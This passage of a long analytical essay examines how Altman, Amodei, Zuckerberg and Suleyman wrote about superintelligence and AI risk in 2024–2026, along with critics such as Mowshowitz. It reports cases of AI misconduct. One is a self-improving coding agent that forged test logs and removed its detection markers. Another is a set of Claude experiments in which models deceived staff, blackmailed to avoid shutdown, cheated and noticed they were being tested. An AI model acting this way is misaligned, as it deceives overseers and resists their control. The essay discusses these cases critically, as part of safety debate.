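P(permanent dictatorship) = P(dictatorship if humans keep control) × P(humans keep control).

Suppose two people both put the first factor at 60 percent. If one is 90 percent confident that humans will keep control, that person should put the probability of dictatorship at 54 percent and of loss of control at 10 percent. If the other is only 20 percent confident, the figures are 12 and 80 percent. Each can be sincerely alarmed and still think the other is working on the wrong problem.

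The complacency charge applies to this part of Amodei's writing only in a narrower form. He wanted governments to act quickly, but his advice makes sense only if developers are likely to keep control of what they build in a hurry, and he hadn't explained why he thought they would. Frightening governments about loss of control wouldn't necessarily make them slow down, though. One of Tegmark's commenters thought that some governments would want to build a dangerous AI in a sealed laboratory to find out what their enemies might soon have. The more dangerous they believed it to be, the more they would spend on building it first, unless someone convinced them that it would escape even from the laboratory.

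## 2025: Altman's calm account of a coming superintelligence

While Amodei was telling governments that time was short, Altman described the same few years much more calmly. In three posts on his website in the first half of 2025, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, that superintelligence was close, and that its arrival would probably be manageable. The complaint that abundance essays make short timelines sound ordinary is based more on these posts than on anything either man wrote in 2024.

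### "Reflections" and "Three Observations"

In *Reflections*, posted in early January, Altman wrote mostly about OpenAI's past. He recalled the launch of ChatGPT, the weekend in November 2023 when the board fired him, and growth from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. Near the end, he wrote that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" that year, and said OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence.

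Altman granted that this sounded like science fiction and that the world would need "to act with great care". In practice, that meant releasing systems gradually and learning from each one, a policy he had defended in 2023. Soares objected at the time that humanity would still get only one try at the system that mattered.

Two weeks later, Altman tried to lower expectations. Rumors had spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, partly because its employees had posted teasers and partly because the writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that its new reasoning models were generating training data for stronger successors. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reported that Altman denied having built AGI and told fans to cut their expectations "100x". He wasn't contradicting himself, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built yet,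 but he had helped create the excitement he was complaining about.

He published *Three Observations* on 9 February, the day before the Paris summit opened. The observations are about economics:

- The intelligence of an AI model is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
- The price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.
- The value to society of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

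Together, the observations support spending more. If I is intelligence and R is resources, then I ≈ log R, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor, say ten. By the last observation, each step multiplies the value by a factor that keeps growing. Eventually a step that multiplies the cost by ten multiplies the value by more than ten, so Altman saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially. He gave no measurements for the claim about value. For prices, he cited a 150-fold drop between GPT-4 in early 2023 and its successor GPT-4o in mid-2024, compared with the roughly 32-fold drop that his rule of a tenfold annual fall would give over a year and a half.

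Altman argued that AI would keep improving for as long as people kept paying, then reassured his readers. "The world will not change all at once; it never does", he wrote. He said people in 2025 would still fall in love, get into fights online and go hiking. He suggested that AI might turn out to be like the transistor, which is everywhere but rarely thought about.

Altman expected some safety decisions to be unpopular. Still, as AGI came closer, he wanted to lean toward giving individuals more control, including by open-sourcing more models (publishing them for anyone to run and modify). He feared that authoritarian governments would otherwise use AI for mass surveillance, but he didn't mention the possibility that no one would control it.

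### What "The Gentle Singularity" forecasts

Altman opens *The Gentle Singularity*, which he posted on 10 June, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. In writing about AI, a singularity is a point at which machines improve so quickly that nobody can foresee what comes next. Kahn (2025) explained to Fortune readers in *Past the event horizon?* that takeoff is the moment when AI begins to improve itself. All three ideas are frightening if taken literally. In his next sentence, Altman writes that things are so far "much less weird" than one would expect.

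Altman wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025. He predicted that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By 2035, he wrote, people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonize space the next.

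This forecast relies on several feedback loops. Valuable AI attracts money for data centers, which run more valuable AI. Once people have built the first million humanoid robots, the robots might be able to mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centers. With automated production, the cost of intelligence should fall toward the cost of electricity.

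Altman considered the loop in AI research itself the most significant. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he imagined doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He called the present stage a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people still did much of the work. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if scientists were really that productive, their wages hadn't doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model, and its answer was that pay depends on bargaining and lags years behind changes in output. That seems right, but Altman's figure is still based on what some scientists say about their own productivity.

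The research loop fits poorly with the essay's title. Under the logarithmic rule from February, if resources grow by the same factor every year, intelligence rises by the same amount every year, in a straight line. That would be a decent argument for a gentle takeoff, though Altman doesn't make it. But suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence now rises by one unit a year, half of it from more chips and half from better research. If AI lets researchers do ten years of work in one, the yearly rise becomes

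0.5 + (10 × 0.5) = 5.5 units.

The resulting stronger AI speeds up research again, and progress accelerates until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. A decade of research in a month would be a 120-fold speedup. Amodei, writing about biology, had been very skeptical of even a century of progress in one year.

Altman expected a gentle transition mainly because people adapt. He conceded that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but thought the world would get rich enough to consider policies it could never have afforded before. After the industrial revolution, people found new things to do and to want, and he expected them to do so again. He also argued that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". In 2020, he wrote, the AI of 2025 would have sounded incredible, yet the years between had felt fairly normal.

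Altman is right about the curve. Anything that doubles every year will be 32 times as large in five years and was one thirty-second as large five years ago, whatever year it is now, so a steep climb ahead doesn't make the present special. But people's ability to check an AI's work doesn't double every year, and even if AI improves along a perfectly smooth curve, at some point it will exceed what people can check.

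### Mowshowitz on what counts as normal

Mowshowitz went through the essay almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing it and said much of it was good. Then he accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

He started with the remark about weirdness, arguing that the world would look strange only after someone had built superintelligence. He called the present "the calm before the storm". He also thought the world looked normal partly because most people had no idea what existing models could do and hadn't tried to find out, so he doubted that "most of us are pretty used to" the technology. He wrote about AI for a living and still hadn't found time to learn everything the latest models could do.

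Mowshowitz's best-known criticism is of a passage in which Altman wrote that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", because people would still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did all of this in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. By that standard, no period of human history has been wildly different from any other. He wrote that the passage "is essentially asserting that people in the 2030s will be alive".

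Altman does go on to say that in other important ways the 2030s will probably be unlike any earlier time. But he presents the survival of ordinary life as the unremarkable part of his forecast, while his critics think it is in doubt. His list of pleasures closely resembles the one in "Three Observations". In February, he used that list to reassure people about the rest of 2025, which was a very safe prediction. Four months later he applied it to the 2030s, by which time he expected superintelligence.

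Mowshowitz answered that people cannot adapt to some changes, which are "like decapitations", because they would be dead. Other changes take away the resources people need to live, or make them compete with something far more capable. He thought the comparison with the industrial revolution failed for a similar reason. Earlier machines were tools that left people free to do other things, whereas an AI that is better at everything would do those things too.

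Altman also expects a gradual "merge" of humans and machines, with some people choosing to "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces. Mowshowitz replied with the history of chess. For a short period after computers began to beat people, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing. Mowshowitz thought medical diagnosis was going the same way. The example is a good one, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. People may remain useful for much longer in work where they disagree about what a good result is.

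Mowshowitz was more forgiving of Altman for not naming the new policies that a richer world could consider, which the journalist Matt Yglesias wanted him to do. Mowshowitz thought Altman had a strong reason not to, because some of those policies would force people to trade away things they hold sacred, and anyone who proposed such a trade before it was clearly necessary would be attacked. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post sympathized, but thought Altman was pretending that no such trades existed.

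Mowshowitz particularly objected to the last line, Altman's hope that humanity will "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". He found it hard not to read this as a request to be left unregulated. This is a guess about Altman's motive, but Altman had told the Senate a month earlier that he feared regulation going too far.

### "Solve the alignment problem"

Altman discussed misalignment in "The Gentle Singularity", so the essay avoids the easiest complaint about "The Intelligence Age", that he left the subject out. He warned early on that "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people" could do a lot of harm. Near the end, he proposed first solving the alignment problem, by which he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems will "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". After that, he wanted to make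 superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

The best defense of the essay is that Altman put alignment ahead of abundance and set a demanding standard for it, a robust guarantee that no one could offer in 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge's *'The Gentle Singularity' If Sam Altman Were Candid* similarly praised the essay for combining optimism with suitable caution, "at least on the surface".

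Mowshowitz objected that Altman told people to solve alignment without proposing how. One of his readers added that nothing in the essay suggested it might be hard. Altman didn't say what OpenAI would do if it had a superintelligence ready but couldn't guarantee that it was aligned, but he did say that most of the path ahead was "now lit" and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". Many alignment researchers would say the least likely part is still ahead if the remaining work includes robustly guaranteeing the alignment of systems smarter than their makers.

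Altman gave social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they use people's short-term preferences to keep them scrolling at the expense of what they want in the long term. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland thought this mischaracterized the problem. He worried most that nobody would be able to align a superintelligence with *any* goal, and less that developers would be able to align it only with short-term ones. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, thought Altman was "wildly optimistic" but had the right target. Aligning an AI with a long-term goal requires being able to align it with some goal, so Altman's first step already includes what Lifland wanted. Lifland replied that the wording and the example together still gave the wrong impression.

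Both have a point. Altman's definition does cover the problem Lifland raised, as Ladish said, but the social media feed is a poor example of it. Mowshowitz, who otherwise found the example helpful, noted that feeds are well aligned with the companies that run them. Engineers know how to make feeds serve users better, and the companies choose not to. A reader could conclude from this example that alignment is mainly a matter of persuading companies to behave well. The example also compares the danger to spending too long on a phone, which sounds milder than Altman's 2015 comparison to a person washing bacteria off their hands.

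Mowshowitz found a deeper conflict in the plan, between having every AI act on what people collectively want and giving each user "a lot of freedom." An AI will sometimes have to either refuse its user or act against the collective. Altman's answer seems to be that society sets "broad bounds" and users are free inside them. This is coherent, and most legal systems work roughly that way. But the plan then depends almost entirely on what the bounds are, and Altman says only that the world should start a conversation about them soon.

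The order of the steps makes this worse, because Altman put the conversation about "how we define collective alignment" in the second step, but developers need the answer to complete the first. They can't guarantee that an AI will do what people collectively want until somebody has decided what that is and whose wishes count. Mowshowitz also wondered how a promise not to concentrate superintelligence in any one country fits with talk that America must win the race. Altman had recently told senators, "We want the whole world on the U.S. stack", meaning American technology from chips to applications.

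OpenAI soon faced a small version of the conflict between users' freedom and their long-term interests when it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, at the end of September. In his launch post, Altman worried about creating an addictive "slop feed". He promised that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better for having used Sora, and that OpenAI would change or even discontinue the app if they didn't. He also wrote that if people truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it. A few days later, in *Sora update #1*, Altman (2025) told users to expect "some missteps", which the company would try to fix quickly.

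Altman's essays apply to superintelligence the method a company can use with a video app, which is to release something, watch what happens and correct it. His critics doubt that people will get the chance to correct a superintelligence.

A week before the Sora launch, Altman had posted "Abundant Intelligence", about the second step of the plan. He wanted to produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He wrote that with ten gigawatts, AI might be able to cure cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and that without enough computing power people would have to choose between the two. At the rate he was aiming for, the ten gigawatts needed for the other goal would take ten weeks to build. He didn't mention alignment, though researchers could use some of the new computing power to work on it.

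### Gradual change as a forecast

A calming essay isn't misleading if the calm is justified. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favor of faster economic growth, was sympathetic to the "gentle" part of Altman's forecast. Important technologies have usually taken a long time to get from the laboratory to the market and raise productivity. He saw no sign of a sudden takeoff in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. He thought the main evidence for short timelines was chief executives' statements and the amount of money investors were putting in.

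If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies did, the singularity is doubtful. Altman would then be right about the pace of social change but probably wrong about colonizing space in the mid-2030s. His forecast requires both that superintelligence transform science within a decade and that people find each year of the change manageable.

Kahn thought Altman might be right about takeoff. His evidence was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrote its own program. The researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo startup Sakana AI had described it a few weeks earlier. The researchers tested the agent on a set of programming problems, then had it study its performance logs and propose one change to its code. They tested the new version and repeated the process. They kept every working version in an archive, including those that scored worse than the versions they came from, so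 that the system could go back and try a different path.

After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on one benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another, where the best agent written by people scored 16 percent. The improvements still helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. That shows the changes were generally useful, but also that the agent had improved the software around the model and not the model itself, which is the limited kind of self-improvement that Altman called larval.

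The agent also sometimes cheated, claiming to have run tests it hadn't and forging logs to show that the code had passed. When the researchers rewarded it for doing this less, it often improved, but in some cases it removed the markers they were using to detect the behavior. They caught this because the agent couldn't alter their record of every change to the code. Kahn concluded that Altman may be right about the event horizon, but that whether the singularity will be gentle remains "very much to be seen".

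Kahn is right that "gentle" could describe either how fast things change or how well they turn out. Altman's evidence is almost entirely about speed. Slow change would help by giving people more time to notice mistakes, but it can still end badly, even if each year feels impressive but manageable. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they have no real influence left.

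The calm of 2020 to 2025 also doesn't show that people will adapt as easily to superintelligence, because the machines of those years were weaker than people in most respects. The period is good evidence of how quickly people get used to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a system can outwit the people trying to correct it.

Not all readers found the essay soothing. Kahn reported that many wondered what OpenAI had discovered that made Altman write it, while others accused him of "shameless hype". One reader of Pethokoukis's newsletter wrote that AI developers were underestimating a "boiling rage" against the technology. Pethokoukis himself liked much of the essay but came closest to stating the charge of normalization. He thought Altman was trying to "normalize the supernormal", and that presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental would make people less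 likely to resist it. His reading shows that the reassuring tone critics described was real, but not whether it reassured readers.

### Altman's reasons for writing

Altman never explained his purpose as fully as Amodei had in "Machines of Loving Grace", but he gave a few reasons in passing. He wrote "Reflections" because the new year had put him in a reflective mood and AGI was getting closer, and he thanked the journalist Josh Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting" it. In "Three Observations", he wrote that with AGI coming into view it was important "to understand the moment we are in". He came closest to giving a reason for "The Gentle Singularity" when he wished for a conversation about the limits society should set on AI.

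Mowshowitz was unimpressed by Altman's call for a conversation about limits. He thought Altman had a chance to join in and instead told everyone else to go first. Altman could have started the conversation by proposing and defending one limit.

Pethokoukis instead read the essay as a well-timed response to a warning and a survey. Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate many office jobs and push unemployment up to 20 percent, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 percent of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56 percent of experts. This reading fits the passages on work, where Altman admits that jobs will disappear and quickly turns to how rich everyone will be. If Pethokoukis is right, Altman wrote the essay to reduce fear, mainly of job loss.

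### What Altman asked of the Senate

Altman had given senators much the same forecast on 8 May, a month before he published the essay. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, predicted capable software agents in 2025, a possible wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He was more definite than in the essay, saying OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In 2016, his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away.

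He also told them that progress was speeding up. Computers had once taken about 20 years to beat humans at a new benchmark, he wrote, then five, and now one or two. He said that AGI wouldn't reach its full potential unless it was safe, and that OpenAI tested its models "relentlessly". He expected the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He made this bright future conditional on an American-led, democratic version of AI prevailing over an authoritarian one, but not on alignment.

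His requests had changed a great deal since 2023. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him telling senators that year that he wanted a new agency to license all AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". His written statement that year applied licensing to both the development and release of powerful models, according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses' to Release New*. The 2025 answers in the table come from the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

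| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from the government | A new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take the license away | A heavy-handed system of prior approval "would be disastrous" |
| Safety standards | The agency should make sure companies comply with them | Industry should work them out first, and a government body could adopt them afterwards |
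| Regulation in general | The government should consider licensing or registration, with incentives to comply | "Some policy is good", but it could easily go too far |

The wording of the question partly explains the difference. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union with a "heavy handed prior approval" process, and another senator said afterwards that nobody on the committee was proposing one. Altman also rejected the idea that self-regulation was enough, and agreed that rules should depend on the level of risk. But a license to develop or release a model is a form of prior approval, and he had called for such licenses two years earlier. He also declined to say that the country needed its standards institute, NIST, to set standards for AI, though the other three witnesses said it did.

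thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quoted a summary of the hearing in which Altman called it disastrous to make developers vet their systems before release. Mowshowitz then asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its own. The summary was loose, since Cruz had asked about approval by the government, and companies can test their models without it. The better criticism is that Altman was asking the public to rely on tests that OpenAI designs and judges for itself.

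The one explanation he gave for the change was that, "as I have learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. He didn't say that he had become less afraid of superintelligence, or that alignment had turned out easier than he expected. The politics had also changed. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential, and the hearing was about how to beat China.

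In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, published in May 2025, Marcus recalled sitting next to Altman at a 2023 hearing and wrote that Washington was no longer afraid enough of AI to seriously consider acting on the risks. "The Gentle Singularity" can't have caused this, because it hadn't been published yet. Altman's 2025 Senate testimony is also stronger evidence of complacency than the essay, because he was speaking to the people who could pass a law, while an essayist may leave out policy. He told them to expect AGI within four years and asked mostly for electricity, data centers and freedom to move quickly.

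### Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a much shorter essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025. Zuckerberg (2025) wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became "a tool for personal empowerment" or a force for replacing large parts of society, and said Meta would build the empowering kind. He acknowledged risks, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to*, highlighted his remark that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

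Critics accused Mark Zuckerberg of thoughtlessness more than of making superintelligence sound safe. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Is Out of Ideas* found no evidence that he had "thought any of this through at all", and predicted that people would use AI for harassment and fake pornography. This is close to the complacency charge, but it concerns people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. The headline of Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* raised a doubt that, if justified, would make him guilty of hype instead.

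In a later letter, Zuckerberg rejected the first step of Altman's plan. "Humanity is not a monoculture", he wrote, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, and he concluded that no technical solution could align an AI with everyone's conflicting values at once. He looked for safety in spreading the technology widely. This avoids Altman's problem of defining what people collectively want, but it doesn't solve the problem Lifland raised. If no one can get a superintelligence to pursue a chosen goal, giving one to everyone makes nobody safer.

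Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, took a different approach in a November 2025 essay on "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that developers deliberately keep within limits and in the service of people. Control is central to his argument, so the objection that Altman mentions alignment only briefly doesn't apply to Suleyman. A critic could still ask how Microsoft would enforce the limits on a system smarter than its engineers.

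## 2025 to January 2026: Amodei's writing on risks and whether it answers the critics

Pace doubted in 2024 that Amodei would write about AI's dangers as fully and readably as he had about its benefits. Over the next fifteen months, Amodei wrote and spoke about these dangers several times, though not always about losing control of AI.

### "The Urgency of Interpretability"

In April 2025, Amodei published the first long piece, "The Urgency of Interpretability", which argued that researchers must learn to see inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. Developers train a model instead of writing it line by line, so even they can't say exactly why it does what it does. Amodei wrote that they therefore struggle to rule out misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or seeking power. He had recommended interpretability to neuroscientists and courts in "Machines of Loving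 Grace", but now he mainly wanted it for catching dangerous models.

Interpretability research was still at an early stage. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features" in a medium-sized model. Features are combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to ideas a person would recognize. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, in which case they had found about 3 percent at most. In a more practical test, one team planted a flaw in a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several did, some of them using interpretability tools.

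Amodei bet that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, researchers would be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before then, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic's goal was to be able to detect most problems by 2027, but Amodei's bet was on the later dates. He came close to agreeing with Habryka, who had complained that nobody knew how to control the explosion.

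Amodei's remedies were more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He thought the controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. This gave the entente strategy a safety purpose that he hadn't mentioned in 2024.

Using up a lead means slowing down, but in a footnote Amodei doubted that companies would do so, even within democracies. He compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown would be just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, but that no such evidence existed yet. He saw interpretability as the most likely way to find it. Interpretability research may therefore have to produce the evidence for a slowdown before it gets the extra time that a slowdown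 would provide and that it needs. The only solution Amodei offered was for researchers to work faster.

### Jobs and state laws

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this. In 2024, he had expected people to keep their jobs for a while, but he now described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year, and a fifth of people have no work.

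Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars, which seems too high. Amodei later imagined AI, chip and application companies taking in a combined total of about $3 trillion a year. A 3 percent tax on that would raise about $90 billion a year, so it would take about eleven years to raise $1 trillion.

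Amodei gave the interview after a day onstage promoting Anthropic's newest model. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) noted that he was also a salesman, and that if a soda executive said better soda-making would ruin the economy, people would think he was lying or deluded. Amodei admitted that his position was strange, but asked those who suspected hype to consider what would happen if the warnings were right.

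The job warning could make people much more worried about AI without making them any more worried about losing control of it.

In June, Amodei wrote an op-ed in The New York Times opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans wanted to include in President Trump's policy bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes him calling the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. According to Quartz, he preferred a national transparency standard but wanted states to remain free to act if there wasn't one. A month earlier, Altman had asked senators mostly for the freedom to move quickly.

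Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* objected that regulation would protect Anthropic from competition. That is a fair suspicion about any established company, but it doesn't fit the laws Amodei ended up supporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI developers to disclose their safety practices, exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the burden falls on Anthropic and its biggest rivals rather than on startups.

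### Five kinds of danger

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026, hoping to "jolt people awake". The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei said his 2024 essay had been about a civilization that had made it to adulthood, and he now wanted to write about the growing up. He said that writing the first essay had felt like giving form to beautiful music, while this one was daunting. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the new essay a sequel, and it repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI word for word.

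Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

| Danger | What Amodei fears | Main remedies he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems develop aims of their own and overpower humanity | Better training, interpretability, monitoring, transparency laws |
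| Misuse for destruction | Someone with no special skill uses AI to make a biological weapon | Filters on models, screening of orders for synthetic genes, better defenses against disease |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government, above all China's, or an AI company uses surveillance, propaganda and drone armies to dominate others | Export controls, AI for democracies' defense, firm limits on its use at home |
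| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth | Better data, reassigning workers, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Reckless changes to human biology, unhealthy dependence on AI, loss of purpose | Mostly the help of AI that people can trust |

The section on biological weapons is the most concrete. Amodei argues that people able to release a plague rarely want to, because they tend to be educated and have a lot to lose, while the people who want to usually lack the skill, which AI could give them. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. The company added filters, which account for almost 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Other protections were weak. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 gene synthesis companies filled an order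 containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Amodei considers the objection that few violent people would have the patience for such a project. He thinks this is the best argument against his worry but doesn't want to rely on it, because one determined person would be enough.

Amodei begins this section by supposing that people have solved the problem of autonomy. The later sections make similar assumptions, so most of the essay still depends on the kind of assumption that Mowshowitz objected to in 2024. But he now states the assumption openly, after a long section on how it could fail.

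### The evidence on misalignment

In that section, Amodei starts by rejecting two views. The first is that AI can't turn on humanity because companies train it to follow instructions. He replies that models have already deceived people, cheated and attempted blackmail, and that training one is more like growing something than building it. The second is that disaster is inevitable, because an AI trained to reach many different goals will learn that power helps with almost all of them and will eventually take it from humans. Amodei considers this a neat theory that people mistake for a proof. He says that models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal but absorb many humanlike personalities from the writing they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

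Amodei accepts a more moderate worry, that models develop odd behaviors for many reasons and some of those behaviors will be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. He thinks the combination of intelligence, independence and poor control is dangerous even if nobody can predict which of these will happen.

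His evidence comes mainly from experiments on Claude:

- When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions.
- When researchers told it that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same.
- When researchers told it not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible, it cheated, decided that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways.

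The researchers fixed the last problem by telling Claude to cheat because this would help them understand the training tasks. Cheating no longer broke a rule, so Claude could do it and still see itself as good.

Critics of these experiments say that the researchers entrap the models. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps nobody has noticed, and that the cheating result came from tasks Anthropic actually uses in training. Tests before release may also miss a misaligned model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized during some of its tests that it was being tested, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

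These results show quite convincingly that developers can't fully predict their models. They are weaker evidence of how often a powerful AI would act against people, since most of the situations were artificial and the models were less capable than the ones Amodei fears. He writes that misalignment has "a measurable probability" but gives no figure, saying only that humanity's odds are "good" if people act decisively. Someone who takes "good" to mean 99 percent should want very different policies from someone who takes it to mean 75 percent.

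### Transparency first, and "a slight moderation"

Amodei's first defense against misalignment is Claude's constitution, the document of values and character that Anthropic trains the model to follow. His goal for 2026 was a model that "almost never" goes against its spirit. That may not be enough for a country of geniuses. To use invented numbers, if 50 million copies each made 1,000 decisions a day and went wrong once in a billion decisions, they would go wrong 50 times a day. Most of these failures might be trivial, but Amodei points out that a small number of misaligned copies could do great harm if attacking turns out to be easier than defending.

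Amodei would use interpretability to check whether the training had worked, and have companies monitor their models and publish the problems they find. He also wants laws, because the least responsible companies won't do this voluntarily. These would start with transparency requirements, with stricter rules added only once there is stronger evidence.

Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, pointed out that this reversed the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic had written that people should act as if they might be in a pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence otherwise. Amodei now wanted better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" before taking much more significant action. He could reply that a company may hold itself to a stricter standard than it asks governments to impose on everyone. But Stewart's objection is strong, because Amodei explains in the same essay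 why the evidence might come too late. A sufficiently capable model could behave well during its tests and hide what it intends to do.

Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He was more open to slowing down in his 2023 testimony.

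He does see a path to "a slight moderation" through the plan from April 2025, in which democracies use up part of the lead they gain from export controls. "Slight" may understate the delay. If powerful AI is one or two years away, as he thinks it may be, using up even one year of the lead would make the wait 50 to 100 percent longer. It is also unclear who would make the companies wait. He imagines a common legal framework for them, but the transparency laws he supports don't require any delay.

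Within five months, Anthropic went further, calling for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, and suggesting that a coordinated slowdown might help the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

### "Doomerism" and the other objections

Mowshowitz called "The Adolescence of Technology" a good essay in many respects, preferred it to what Altman had been writing, and said it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. But he was angry about the passage on "doomerism". Amodei used the word both for believing that doom is inevitable and for thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers,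 and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a political backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were mostly thinking about AI's opportunities.

Amodei put much of the blame for Washington's loss of concern on people who had warned too loudly. He didn't consider whether hopeful essays by company leaders, including his own, had contributed. Mowshowitz blamed a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests and the natural tendency to relax when nothing terrible has happened yet, though neither man offered much evidence for his explanation.

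Mowshowitz considered "doomerism" a slur, and thought "quasi-religious" served to lower the status of anyone more worried than Amodei. Stewart added that since Amodei didn't name the people he was criticizing, he could deny having misrepresented them. Mowshowitz thought Amodei had misrepresented them, and quoted Yudkowsky, who explained that the argument about power doesn't require an AI with only one goal. An AI that aims to make both paperclips and staples has just as much use for the world's resources as one that aims to make only paperclips.

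Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but Amodei also doubts that models pursue their goals so consistently. Mowshowitz answers that an AI's psychological quirks will fade as it becomes more capable, much as experts in a narrow field come to act more like perfect players. Results from today's models can't settle that, because the disagreement is about much stronger ones.

Mowshowitz also repeated Greenblatt's 2024 complaint that the AIs in Amodei's "country of geniuses" never seem to get any smarter. Amodei now writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its successors on its own, yet he mostly treats the country's abilities as fixed when he discusses the five dangers. Mowshowitz himself gave powerful AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so his timeline was no shorter than Amodei's.

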